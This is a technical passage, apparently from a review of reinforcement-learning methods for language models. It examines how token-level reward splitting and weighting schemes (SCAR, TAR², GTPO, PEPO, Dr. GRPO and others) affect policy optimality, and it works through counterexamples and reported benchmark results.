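The error arises because the second word's Shapley value is the average of its effect in context and its effect alone. For the last token of a response with $T$ tokens, the complete prefix has a weight of only $1/T$ in the average, and all the other contexts contain blanks. If the reward model's scores were additive, with each token contributing a fixed amount regardless of the others, the context wouldn't matter and the split would be prefix-only, but negation, reference and argument all break additivity.

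#### SCAR

SCAR, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses Shapley values as token rewards. Computing them exactly requires a score for each of the $2^N$ groups of $N$ units, so SCAR uses tokens as units for short responses, grammatical phrases for medium ones, and sentences for long ones. It then replaces Shapley values with Owen values, which are computed by sorting the units into nested groups and adding outside groups only as whole blocks. This reduces the number of scores from exponential to quadratic in $N$. SCAR assigns each unit's value to its last token and mixes it with the original reward in a proportion $\alpha$.

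Theorem 3.1 states that SCAR and the original reward have the same optimal policies. The proof in the appendix uses the potential theorem, which requires the added reward to be a change in a potential, but it never constructs that potential. Instead, it shows that the rewards over a response sum to $R$, so each policy has the same expected total reward under both rewards. This is correct, but it is return equivalence, which guarantees nothing about an update that uses reward-to-go. The proof therefore does not support the paper's statement that SCAR preserves the optimal policy "via potential-based reward shaping".

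The sum also depends on defining the score of blank text as zero. SCAR fills the missing positions with empty spaces. If an implementation instead subtracts the reward model's actual score for blank text, the total falls by that score. This reduction is constant for a given prompt only if long and short blanks score the same.

In the film-review example, the update favours "bad" as long as $\alpha$ is below about 0.94. Cao and colleagues used 0.8 for writing positive film reviews and following instructions, but 1.0 for summaries. They trained with PPO and averaged the reward model's test scores over five runs:

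| Task | Response length in tokens | Reward at the end | Equal split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 16–24 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries (TL;DR) | up to 53 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Instructions (Anthropic HH) | 8–256 | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

SCAR scored highest on every task. Language models acting as judges also preferred its summaries to those from ordinary training in 61.2% of about 1,000 comparisons, and its instruction responses in 56.3% of about 1,000. So a split with no theoretical guarantee can still train better than leaving the reward at the end of the response, at least when responses are short and the reward model can score fragments sensibly. Cao and colleagues point out that a program that only checks a final answer cannot score fragments this way.

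The equal split did worse than the undivided reward only on the instruction task, where response lengths vary most. This is consistent with the length bias, but a single task is weak evidence for it.

Computing the shares takes a lot of GPU time. In summarization, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours when each token got its own share and 7 when each phrase did. The two versions reached similar rewards, but each was run only once.

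#### SHAP and LIME shares

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, make a more general claim. They take token scores from two tools for explaining a model's predictions. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a small linear model to the scores of partly masked copies of the response. Both produce an additive explanation

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i,$$

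where $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked. Proposition 1 states that any such explanation gives a potential-based reward and so keeps the same optimal policy.

The proof defines the potential of a state as a mixing weight times the sum of the scores $\phi_i$ for the tokens written so far. This repeats ABC's mistake, because each $\phi_i$ is a coefficient in an explanation of one finished response. The score of "not" is 0.625 in "not bad" and −0.225 in "not good". The explanation is additive over the masks of a single response, but for the potential theorem to apply, the scores would have to stay the same across responses.

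The method also passes the token scores through a softmax before training, so it trains on different quantities from those in the proof. The softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the method multiplies each share by the response's reward. In the paper's worked example, "I like apples" has a reward of 2.1 and Shapley values of about 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. After the softmax, the token rewards are 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05. A token with a negative Shapley value would receive a positive reward whenever the total reward is positive, so the method loses its main advantage over attention. When a long response has many small scores, the softmax splits the reward almost equally, which brings in the length bias of an equal split.

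Koo and colleagues compute Owen values, which equal Shapley values only in special cases, so their supporting claim that the two are provably equal is also wrong. Both add up to the same total, so using Owen values instead can change the individual shares but not their sum.

Koo and colleagues expected no large gains from the explanations alone, and their results were consistent with that. On a set of helpfulness dialogues, the average reward was 5.94 for ordinary training, 5.91 with SHAP and 5.86 with LIME. When GPT-4 compared each model with its starting point, the win rates were 48.7%, 54.0% and 54.4%, respectively. The best version combined SHAP and LIME, with mixing weights chosen by Bayesian optimization, a method for searching over settings that take a lot of compute to test. It reached a reward of 6.58 and a win rate of 56.3%. The search used 25 short training runs, continued training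 from the best of them and selected by validation reward, so part of the gain may come from the search and the extra training.

A later method, *SSVPO* (2026), applies Shapley values to steps of mathematical reasoning by rearranging the steps into alternative chains. According to its abstract, the paper proves that the credits are fair and that using them as a baseline for advantages is consistent with PPO, and the method improves accuracy by up to 11.6% on seven benchmarks. Shapley fairness concerns how a fixed payoff is divided and has no direct bearing on whether the average update is correct.

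### TAR²: shares for several agents

Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, split a team's final reward among several agents as well as over time. Agent $i$ receives at step $t$

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_t\; R(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the whole episode. The agents' weights add up to 1 at each step and the time weights add up to 1 over the episode. A network computes both, and its inputs deliberately include the final state and action, so that early steps get credit according to how the episode ended.

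The proof of policy preservation uses the potential $R(\tau)\sum_{t' \le t} w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t'} w^{\text{time}}_{t'}$. Like ABC's, this potential contains the final reward and weights that depend on how the trajectory ends, so it is not a function of the state.

The final potential is a bigger problem here than it is for ABC. One agent's rewards add up to $\delta_i(\tau) R(\tau)$, where $\delta_i$ is that agent's overall share of the episode. Suppose an agent can lead the team to a reward of 1, of which it receives 10%, or to a reward of 0.8, of which it receives 90%. Its own totals are 0.1 and 0.72. Adding the original team reward, as the paper's formal definition does, makes them 1.1 and 1.52. Either way, the agent does better by choosing the worse outcome for the team, so the split changes its best policy. Only the sum of rewards over all agents keeps the best policy unchanged, but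 each agent learns from its own reward.

Kapoor and colleagues also claim that every agent's gradient keeps its original direction. Their derivation arrives at

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_{i,t}\Big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_i(\tau)\,R(\tau)\big]$$

and treats $\delta_i$ as a positive factor that changes only the length of the gradient. Since $\delta_i$ varies between episodes, it cannot move outside the expectation. In the example the two gradients point in opposite directions. The claim would hold if each agent's overall share were the same in every episode.

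In tests on a simplified StarCraft game and simulated football, TAR² learned faster than earlier methods for splitting team rewards. These results don't depend on the theorems, but they also aren't evidence that the theorems are correct.

### When later information is harmless

All these failures come from the term $\mathbb{E}[g_t L_t]$. It is zero when the average of $L_t$, given the prefix, is the same whichever token the model writes next. This holds if $L_t$ is independent of token $t$ given the prefix. Information from later in the response is then harmless and can even help.

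Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for baselines. In their example, Alice, a beginner, plays football with strangers and wins because a teammate turns out to be excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce all of Alice's moves, including her mistakes. The teammate's skill becomes clear only during the game, but Alice's play does not cause it, so it is fair to subtract its effect from the result.

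Let $\Phi_t$ be any quantity computed from the whole episode (here $\Phi$ denotes information, not a potential). If $\Phi_t$ is independent of action $t$ given the state, then the expected return given the state and $\Phi_t$ is a valid baseline, and the resulting advantage has variance no higher than with the ordinary value function.

The two-token example meets the condition at the uniform policy, because C and D are equally likely after A and after B. The baseline for the first token can therefore depend on the second. The average reward is 0.75 for responses ending in C and 0.35 for those ending in D. Subtracting these averages from the reward gives the correct average first-token update, 0.025, and reduces the variance from 0.020 to 0.010.

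If the model learns to write C 90% of the time after A but still half the time after B, seeing C becomes evidence that the first token was A. The corresponding baselines are then 0.82 and 0.45, and the average update is 0.068 instead of the true gradient of 0.105, because subtracting the baseline removes part of A's real advantage. If $\Phi_t$ reveals the action completely, the subtraction removes all of the advantage and the model learns nothing.

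A second theorem repairs this case. It multiplies the baseline by

$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \Phi_t)},$$

the probability of the action before seeing $\Phi_t$ divided by its probability afterwards. The update is then correct for any $\Phi_t$ that never rules out an action the policy might have taken. The cost is that the ratio can be large, so the variance may rise.

In practice Mesnard and colleagues train a network to extract $\Phi_t$ from the episode. It learns to predict the return, and a penalty applies whenever a second network can guess the action from $\Phi_t$. They tested it on these tasks, among others:

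- In a one-step task, the agent has to match a number between −10 and 10, and random noise corrupts the reward. Afterwards it sees feedback that mixes the noise with its own action. Ordinary policy gradients got much worse as the noise grew, while the new method hardly changed. With very little noise it did worse than at higher noise levels, because $\Phi_t$ still leaked some information about the action. Weakening the independence penalty made performance collapse.
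- In a grid world, the agent must pick up a key, collect apples of random value, and then open a door for a small reward. The ordinary method needed about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, and the new one learned much sooner. When the apples had a fixed value, both solved the task.

For text, the condition is hard to meet. The model writes every later token after reading the current one, so later text nearly always carries information about it. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), for example, rewards each token by the estimated change in the final score when a neutral token replaces it. This works well for the last token, because the subtracted score depends only on the prefix. For an earlier token, the subtracted score also depends on the later text, which the model wrote in reaction to the original token. The estimated changes also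 need not add up to the reward. In "not bad" they would be 0.95 and 0.7, a total of 1.65 for a response that earned 1.

A baseline can safely take into account an event outside the model, such as a web server failing during a tool-using run, if the cause is unrelated to what the model wrote.

### Counterfactual Shapley credit

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) combines Shapley values with this kind of independence, and replaces blanked-out text with simulated alternatives. For a group of actions, the method reruns the episode with fresh choices from a baseline policy at those steps, and reuses the original random outcomes wherever the rerun reaches the same state and action. The group's payoff is the actual return minus the rerun's return. The method assumes that the randomness is independent across different states and actions. This restricts only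 how one models the problem, because any Markov decision process can be represented this way. The method also requires a simulator that can restart from earlier points, which a language model generating its own text provides.

The credits $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_T$ add up to $R - R'$, where $R'$ is the return of a rerun in which the baseline policy makes every choice. The original actions don't affect $R'$, so $R'$ satisfies the independence condition, and multiplying every token's update by $R - R'$ gives the correct gradient. For text, this is broadcasting with the reward of a second, independently sampled response as the baseline.

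Li and colleagues claim more. Lemma 3.5 states that the gradient is also correct when each action's update uses only its own credit:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \phi_t\, g_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t g_t\Big].$$

Their proof shows only that $R'$ drops out when it multiplies the sum of all the $g_t$. That establishes the result for the total credit, and the step from there to individual credits is missing. The two-token example shows that it matters. With the uniform policy as its own baseline, the average credits are:

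| Response | $R - 0.55$ | Credit for token 1 | Credit for token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| AD | −0.35 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| BC or BD | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The first token's average update is 0.025, which is correct. The update to the choice between C and D after A is 0.075, but the true gradient is 0.1. Reward-to-go gives the same 0.075, because no rewards follow the second token.

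For text, a weaker result does hold when the current policy is its own baseline. Consider the reruns that enter token $t$'s credit. If they have changed an earlier token, the rest of the text no longer depends on the original token $t$, and the comparison averages zero. If they have left the prefix intact by chance, the comparison measures the token's true advantage. The average credit is therefore the true advantage times

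$$c(h_t) = \int_0^1 \prod_{k<t} \big(1 - u + u\,\pi(y_k \mid h_k)\big)\, du,$$

which is the chance that replacing a random selection of earlier tokens reproduces the same prefix. In the example it is 0.75 for the second token. The factor is positive and depends only on the prefix, so on average the credits rank the candidates for each token correctly. But it can be very small. If each of the first 99 tokens had a probability of 0.5, the hundredth token's update shrinks to 2% of its proper size. With shared parameters, such unequal scaling can also change where training settles.

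According to Theorem 3.7, the redistributed problem has the same optimal policies as the original. This is true if the baseline policy is fixed, because the expected total credit is then the policy's expected reward minus a constant. But in training, Li and colleagues use the current policy as its own baseline. The expected total credit is then zero for every policy, so every policy maximizes it. The proof gets the right gradient by holding the baseline fixed while differentiating, but equal gradients computed this way don't prove that the two objectives have the same maximizers.

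The experiments used small problems with a few discrete states. In one, the first of 100 actions selects a branch where the reward depends on either the last action or chance alone. Without added noise, several older methods did as well as the new method or better. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, the new method succeeded most often across 50 runs per setting.

The second problem is a lock that opens only after a chain of correct actions, and at every step the agent can quit for a smaller reward. All runs started with one successful episode in memory. Only the new method still worked on chains longer than 10 steps, and only when it replayed the episodes with the largest credits. It needed fewer real episodes than the other methods, but it ran 16 reruns for each one, so it had no advantage in total simulation. For a language model, each rerun would mean generating another response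 or the rest of one.

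## Weighting each token's update instead of splitting the reward

Many recent methods keep a single reward for the whole response and multiply each token's part of the update by a non-negative weight, so the update for one response is $A(y)\sum_t w_t\, g_t$. Weighting cannot change which policy is best, but it can change where training ends, and return equivalence does not cover this effect. The effect depends mainly on the information used to set the weights.

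### How a weight changes the average update

Let a token's signal after a prefix be the average of $w_t A(y)$ over the responses that continue the prefix with that token. If each prefix has its own parameters, training shifts probability towards the tokens with higher signals.

If the weight depends only on the prefix, all candidate tokens share it, so their signals keep the order of their true advantages, and the weight only makes learning at that prefix faster or slower. This condition is stricter than the one for token rewards, which may also depend on the token just written. A weight that depends on that token can reverse the order. For example, if one token leads to a reward of 0.6 and another to 0.5, weights of 0.5 and 1 turn these into signals of 0.3 and 0.5. Subtracting the value of the prefix first would prevent the reversal here, because the better token's advantage would be positive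 and the other's negative. Entropy, the average surprisal over all possible next tokens, meets the stricter condition, but the surprisal of the token actually written does not, because it depends on that token.

Even a weight that depends only on the prefix can produce an update that is not the gradient of any objective. In the two-token example, suppose one parameter controls the choice of A, another controls the choice of C after A, and the first and second tokens have weights 1.5 and 0.5. If the update were the gradient of some function, the first parameter's update would change with the second parameter at the same rate as the second parameter's update changes with the first. At the uniform policy, these rates are 0.075 and 0.025. This does no harm when the parameters are separate, because each part of the update still moves its parameter in the direction that increases expected reward.

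When tokens share parameters, weighting their updates can change where training ends. In the earlier case, a single parameter sets the probabilities of A and C to the same value $p$. The true gradient is proportional to $1.6p - 0.3$, so unweighted training reaches AC from any start above about 0.19. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the update is proportional to $1.6p - 0.45$, and the threshold rises to about 0.28. For a run that starts at $p = 0.25$, the weights therefore change the outcome from AC, with a reward of 1, to BD, with a reward of 0.5.

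#### A weight that reverses the order

Whole-response weights can fail even with separate parameters. Suppose token *a* leads to success 60% of the time and token *b* 40% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and a baseline of 0.5. After *a*, successes have a weight of 0.5 and failures a weight of 1. After *b*, it is the other way round. The signals are

$$a:\ 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1 \times 0.5 = -0.05, \qquad b:\ 0.4 \times 1 \times 0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = +0.05.$$

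Without weights they would be +0.1 and −0.1. The weighted update favours the token that fails more often. If the success rates and weights stay fixed, training ends with the model always writing *b*.

The average weight is 0.7 for both tokens, so neither receives more weight overall. The reversal comes from the covariance in

$$\mathbb{E}[wA] = \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[A] + \mathrm{Cov}(w, A),$$

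where all averages are over responses that contain the token. For *a*, the product of the averages is 0.07 and the covariance is −0.12.

A rule that normalizes the weights to average 1 over each response can produce these weights. Let *a* and *b* be two tool calls, and suppose the model writes one more token after the tool replies. The rule scores the first token 1. It scores the second token 3 if *a* succeeded or *b* failed, and 1 otherwise. Dividing each score by the response's average gives the first token a weight of $1/2 = 0.5$ when the second token scores 3 and $1/1 = 1$ when it scores 1, as in the example. The first token's weight therefore depends on what came later, even though its score is always 1.

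Limiting the ratio between the largest and smallest weights restricts when a reversal can occur. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, rewards are 0 or 1, and the largest possible weight is $\kappa$ times the smallest. A reversal is then possible only if the success rates of the two tokens differ by less than $(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$. For $\kappa = 2$ this limit is one third, so it does not rule out a reversal in the example, where the gap is 0.2.

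### Dividing by length

GRPO applies one weight to each whole response by dividing the sum over its tokens by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this length factor a bias and replace it with a constant. Ielanskyi and colleagues hold that Dr. GRPO, not GRPO, changes the optimal policy, because Dr. GRPO's coefficients, unlike GRPO's, do not sum to 1.

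A small example settles the disagreement by showing that dividing by response length, which makes the coefficients sum to 1, can change the optimum. The model's first token decides between a response of 100 tokens with a reward of 1 and a response of 10 tokens with a reward of 0.6, and the rest of the text follows automatically. Without a baseline, dividing by length gives the first token a signal of $1/100 = 0.01$ for the long response and $0.6/10 = 0.06$ for the short one, so the model learns to write the short, worse response. This is plain REINFORCE with the reward $R/T$, so it maximizes expected reward per token. Dividing by a constant preserves the ratio of the two rewards, so the model learns to write the long response.

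The picture changes with an exact mean baseline. If the model writes the long response with probability $p$, the mean reward is $0.6 + 0.4p$. The long response is always above it and the short one always below it, so dividing by any positive number keeps the signs. The table gives the first-token signals at $p = 0.5$, where the baseline is 0.8:

| Divisor | Long, no baseline | Short, no baseline | Long, with baseline | Short, with baseline |
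|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own length (GRPO) | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.002 | −0.020 |
| A constant, here 100 (Dr. GRPO) | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Average length in the group, 16 responses (DAPO) | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.0036 | −0.0040 |

This holds for more than two responses if training can adjust the probability of each complete response separately. At a resting point, all the responses the model still writes must have the same weighted advantage. Their unweighted advantages average zero, so that shared value must be zero, and the responses all get the same reward. If a better response exists, its advantage is positive, so any small probability it has will grow. Length division with an exact mean baseline therefore changes the speed of learning but leaves the best response as the only stable end point.

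The baseline no longer gives that protection when the result is still random after the choice is made. Suppose tool call *a* succeeds 60% of the time, with 200 tokens in successful runs and 100 in failed ones, while *b* succeeds 40% of the time with the lengths reversed. The resulting weights are those from the counterexample divided by 100, so the update favours *b* despite the baseline. Dr. GRPO's constant gives the right order here too. GRPO's length factor is a bias, but a good baseline often makes it harmless.

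#### DAPO's token average

DAPO is a widely used variant of GRPO from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025). Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, list its four changes. It raises the upper clipping limit, skips groups in which all responses are right or all are wrong, penalizes overlong responses, and averages the loss over all tokens in the batch. The last change affects how tokens are weighted. GRPO averages within each response first, so every response counts equally, while DAPO divides every token's loss by the same number.

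That divisor still varies a little from batch to batch, because a batch with more long responses contains more tokens. The effect is small in a group of 16, as the table shows. In a group of two with no baseline, the signals would be 0.014 for the long response and 0.035 for the short one, so training would favor the short one. With realistic batch sizes, DAPO's average is close to Dr. GRPO's constant.

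Tan and colleagues also argue for the token average, but their reasons are unsound. GRPO's division by length gives each token of a longer correct response less weight, so it does not imply "the longer, the better" for correct responses, as they claim. The division favours length only in wrong responses, where it weakens the penalty on each token of a longer response.

The variance argument compares two baselines, the plain mean of the rewards in a group and a mean that weights each response's reward by its length. The proof that the weighted mean has lower variance treats the rewards of all tokens as independent. But the tokens of a response share one reward, so a group of $G$ responses contains only $G$ independent values. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one reward and lengths are unrelated to rewards, the plain mean has variance $\sigma^2/G$, and no weighting can reduce it. For two responses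 of 100 and 10 tokens, the plain mean has variance $0.50\sigma^2$ and the length-weighted mean has variance $0.83\sigma^2$.

### Keeping only the uncertain tokens

The simplest token weight is a mask, which gives some tokens a weight of 1 and the rest 0. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed training only on high-entropy tokens. The idea is that these tokens mark points in the reasoning where the model could plausibly continue in several ways. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) used this rule, keeping the top 20% of tokens by entropy, as a baseline for its own method.

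Entropy depends only on the prefix, but giving a prefix zero weight stops learning there. If the model writes the wrong token with 99% probability after some prefix, its entropy there is only 0.056, so the mask will usually exclude that position and the mistake will get no direct correction. Because the threshold is relative, the prefix can return to the update once the model becomes more certain elsewhere.

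The mask removes less than it seems to, because unweighted training already concentrates on uncertain tokens. The average gradient for a choice between two tokens is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when they are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. Similarly, Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a segment's importance measured by deleting it correlated strongly with its importance measured by gradients. They concluded that using the deletion measure as a training weight would largely repeat what gradient descent already does.

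Results with the mask vary by task. In mathematics, Tan and colleagues found that adding it to DAPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on AIME 2024 from 21.2% to 30.8%. In visual reasoning, Li and colleagues found that it did worse than GRPO. On five geometry and logic tests, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 31.4% with the mask and 32.6% with GRPO, while a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 18.5% with the mask and 33.7% with GRPO. On a task that involved locating objects in images, all three runs with the mask collapsed.

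### GTPO: more credit for uncertainty

Tan and colleagues' Group Token Policy Optimization (GTPO) keeps every token and adjusts its credit by entropy. In correct responses, it gives more credit to uncertain tokens to reward exploration that worked. In wrong responses, it penalizes confident tokens more.

For token $t$ of response $i$, let $H_{i,t}$ be the entropy of the next-token distribution when the model wrote it. If $d_t$ correct responses and $m_t$ wrong ones are long enough to have a token at position $t$, the shaped rewards are

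$$\tilde r^{+}_{i,t} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2\, \frac{H_{i,t}}{\sum_k H_{k,t}}\, d_t, \qquad \tilde r^{-}_{j,t} = -\alpha_1 - \alpha_2\, \frac{1/H_{j,t}}{\sum_k 1/H_{k,t}}\, m_t.$$

The first sum runs over the correct responses and the second over the wrong ones. The experiments used $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$. With these values, if two correct responses have entropies of 0.3 and 0.1 at the same position, their tokens there receive 1.15 and 1.05, respectively. If the two responses are wrong instead, the tokens receive −1.05 and −1.15.

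These amounts work as weights, despite their name, because GTPO turns each one into an advantage for its own token without adding in the amounts for later tokens.

#### The "same global optimum" theorem

Theorem 2.4 states that GTPO has the same global optimum as DAPO. The proof has two parts, and neither supports the conclusion.

The first part shows, by simple arithmetic, that if $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$, the shaped rewards of the correct responses at each position have the same sum as the original rewards. The sum of 1.1 used in the experiments only rescales the rewards. Tan and colleagues infer that GTPO is an "unbiased augmentation" of DAPO's objective. But RUDDER's theorem requires the sum over the tokens of *one response* to stay the same, whereas GTPO preserves the sum over *different responses* at one position. A rule that swapped the rewards of AC and AD whenever both appeared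 in a group would also preserve the sum at each position, but it would teach the model to write AD.

GTPO doesn't make swaps of this kind, because only correct responses share the positive amounts and each of them starts with a reward of 1. But it does change their totals. With $\alpha_1 = 0.9$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$, two correct responses with entropies of 0.3 and 0.1 at every token would average 1.05 and 0.95 per token, respectively.

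The second part argues that the difference between GTPO's gradient and GRPO's disappears as training goes on. It assumes that the entropies of any two correct responses at the same position approach a ratio of 1. The deviation from the original reward is

$$\delta_{i,t} = \alpha_2\left(\frac{H_{i,t}}{\bar H_t} - 1\right),$$

where $\bar H_t$ is the average entropy at that position. Assuming that the ratios approach 1 is therefore the same as assuming that the weights become uniform, which is what the argument set out to prove.

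The assumption also doesn't follow from the model becoming more certain. For example, entropies of $2/k$ and $1/k$ after $k$ training steps both shrink to zero while their ratio stays at 2. Position 500 may fall in the middle of a number in one solution and at the start of a new argument in another, so there is little reason to expect equal entropies there. In the experiments, the entropy under GTPO fell at first and then rose, which Tan and colleagues present as a benefit. Even if the two gradients agreed in the end, the earlier updates could already have led to a different model.

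#### A better argument for the shaped rewards

A different argument gives part of the result. Let $u$ be the amount for a correct response at some prefix and $-v$ the amount for a wrong one. If a token leads to success with probability $q$, its signal is

$$q\,u - (1-q)\,v = (u+v)\,q - v.$$

Neither the entropy at the prefix nor the other responses in the group depend on which token the model writes next, so $u$ and $v$ have the same averages for every candidate, and the signal rises with $q$. With separate parameters for each prefix, GTPO's shaped rewards therefore rank the tokens correctly. The shaping amounts to a positive weight and a baseline, both fixed before the model chooses the token.

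This works because GTPO compares each token's entropy with those at the same position in other responses. Tan and colleagues mention comparing tokens within one response as an alternative and leave open which is better. Comparing within a response would make a token's weight depend on later tokens in the same response, so a reversal would be possible.

#### What the normalization does

The argument covers the shaped rewards, but GTPO normalizes them before training. Its Equation 6 subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, separately for the positive and negative rewards, and it allows two readings. The positive set may contain only tokens from correct responses. Or it may contain every token in the batch, since the definitions also assign a positive reward of 0 to each token of a wrong response. The table applies both readings to the four tokens from the example:

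| Token | Shaped reward | Advantage if each set has only its own tokens | Advantage if the zeros count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response, entropy 0.3 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.09 |
| Correct response, entropy 0.1 | 1.05 | −1 | 0.91 |
| Wrong response, entropy 0.3 | −1.05 | 1 | −0.91 |
| Wrong response, entropy 0.1 | −1.15 | −1 | −1.09 |

On the first reading, the mean of the positive set is $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$. In a correct response, every token with entropy below the average for its position then gets a negative advantage, so the update makes it less likely. In this example the advantages are the same for correct and wrong responses, so the model learns nothing about which answers are right. The size of $\alpha_2$ makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

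When entropies vary more, this reading can even give a token a lower advantage in a correct response than in a wrong one. Suppose three correct responses have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 at a position, and three wrong responses have the same entropies there. The token with entropy 0.2 then gets an advantage of −0.46 if its response is correct and +0.16 if it is wrong.

The second reading mostly avoids these problems. Low-entropy tokens in correct responses keep a positive advantage unless correct responses contain more than about 91% of all tokens in the set. If the set is a group of 16 equally long responses and 15 are correct, tokens with less than 31% of the average entropy for their position still get a negative advantage. Such a high share of correct tokens would be rare over a whole batch of mixed problems. According to the text around the equation, the normalization covers all tokens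 in the batch, which fits the second reading better. The results also fit it better, because it is hard to see how a model could have improved on mathematics with advantages that ignored correctness.

#### Results

Tan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. They also tested GRPO-S, which applies the same idea to whole responses: each correct response gets a bonus according to its average entropy, and all its tokens share the result. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 32 attempts per question:

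| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 28.4 | 15.0 | 78.6 |
| | DAPO | 21.2 | 13.3 | 78.9 |
| | DAPO with high-entropy mask | 30.8 | 15.2 | 79.3 |
| | GTPO | 34.2 | 16.7 | 80.2 |
| | GRPO-S | 34.7 | 18.3 | 80.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | GRPO | 29.2 | 17.7 | 84.2 |
| | DAPO | 34.1 | 21.7 | 84.5 |
| | DAPO with high-entropy mask | 34.7 | 23.2 | 85.2 |
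| | GTPO | 35.2 | 26.9 | 85.7 |
| | GRPO-S | 35.5 | 25.1 | 85.8 |

GTPO beat GRPO, DAPO and the mask in every column. The paper highlights a larger gain of 29.4 points in the share of AIME 2024 questions that the smaller model solved at least once in 32 attempts. That gain is over DAPO, which did worse than plain GRPO in this setting. The gain over the mask is 10.7 points.

The comparison with GRPO-S is more informative about token weights. GRPO-S gives all tokens in a response the same credit, yet it matched or beat GTPO in five of the six comparisons (counting a difference of 0.1 as a match) and trailed only on AIME 2025 with the larger model. On MATH-500 and AIME 2024, the two were never more than half a point apart. So the benefit may come mainly from favouring uncertain responses, rather than from favouring particular tokens within them.

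The experiments also included a new penalty for overlong responses, which lowers the reward of some correct answers to easy questions by up to 0.5. Tan and colleagues describe the penalty as part of their own set-up, so it may account for some of the gains over the other methods. The penalty also violates the theorem's assumption that every correct response has a reward of 1.

### PEPO: weights that average 1

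Li and colleagues' Perception-Exploration Policy Optimization (PEPO) trains models that reason about images. For each token, it measures how similar the model's internal state is to its internal states for the image, averaged over all layers. A token with high similarity, such as the name of an angle in a diagram, gets more weight, and high entropy increases the weight further.

PEPO scales both measures to run from 0 to 1 within each response. If $s_t$ is the scaled similarity and $e_t$ is the sum of the two measures minus its average over the response, the weight is

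$$w_t = T \cdot \mathrm{softmax}_t\big((1 + \alpha \tanh e_t)\, s_t\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is at most 0.1 in the main experiments. The advantage of each token is $[(1-\lambda) + \lambda w_t]\,A$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0 to 1 during training.

Li and colleagues prove in the appendix that the weights average 1, so the advantages in a response still add up to $TA$. They conclude that the overall size of the gradient stays consistent with GRPO and that only the distribution of credit changes. The first conclusion does not follow, because tokens contribute gradients of different sizes. Suppose $g_t$ has length 0.5 for an uncertain token and 0.01 for a nearly certain one, and the two gradients affect separate parameters. Weights of 1.5 for the uncertain token and 0.5 for the other average 1, but they make the update about 50% longer than equal weights would.

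Weights that average 1 over every response can also change the direction of the update, as in the tool-call counterexample, where they reverse the order of two tokens. PEPO's scaling and softmax both use the finished response, so its weights can in principle vary with the outcome in the same way. However, its largest weight is at most about three times its smallest. Under the bound above, a reversal would therefore require success rates less than 50 percentage points apart, which in practice rules out reversals only for very clear choices.

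PEPO improved on GRPO on the same five geometry and logic tests. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 36.7% with PEPO and 32.6% with GRPO, and the smaller model averaged 37.3% with PEPO and 33.7% with GRPO. PEPO's gain over DAPO was 5.2 points for the smaller model but only 0.5 for the larger. Most of the benefit came from image similarity, since the larger model still averaged 36.2% with $\alpha = 0$, which removes entropy from the formula.

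Raising $\lambda$ gradually also helped. On the validation questions of Geometry3K, one of the five tests, PEPO scored 22.8% with the gradual schedule and 19.8% with full weights from the start, while GRPO scored 19.0%. The schedule makes PEPO identical to GRPO at the beginning of training, when the model is furthest from its final behaviour.

### S2T-RLHF: a sum that training does not use

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting a noisy reward directly among tokens can make training unstable. Its method first divides the reward among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

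To estimate a sentence's influence, the method creates up to three variants with one word deleted and records how the reward and the sentence's embedding change. A regression turns these changes into an influence vector $v_i$, which points in the direction that raises the reward. A formula from bargaining theory converts the vectors into shares. With $M_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j$, it looks for positive numbers $\beta_i$ that satisfy

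$$(M\beta)_i = \frac{1}{\beta_i}$$

and gives sentence $i$ a share proportional to $(M\beta)_i$. If the influence vectors are at right angles to one another, the solution is $\beta_i = 1/\lVert v_i \rVert$, and each share is proportional to $\lVert v_i \rVert$. The share then measures how sensitive the reward is to the sentence, whether the sentence helps or hurts. A harmful sentence in a good response can receive a large positive share.

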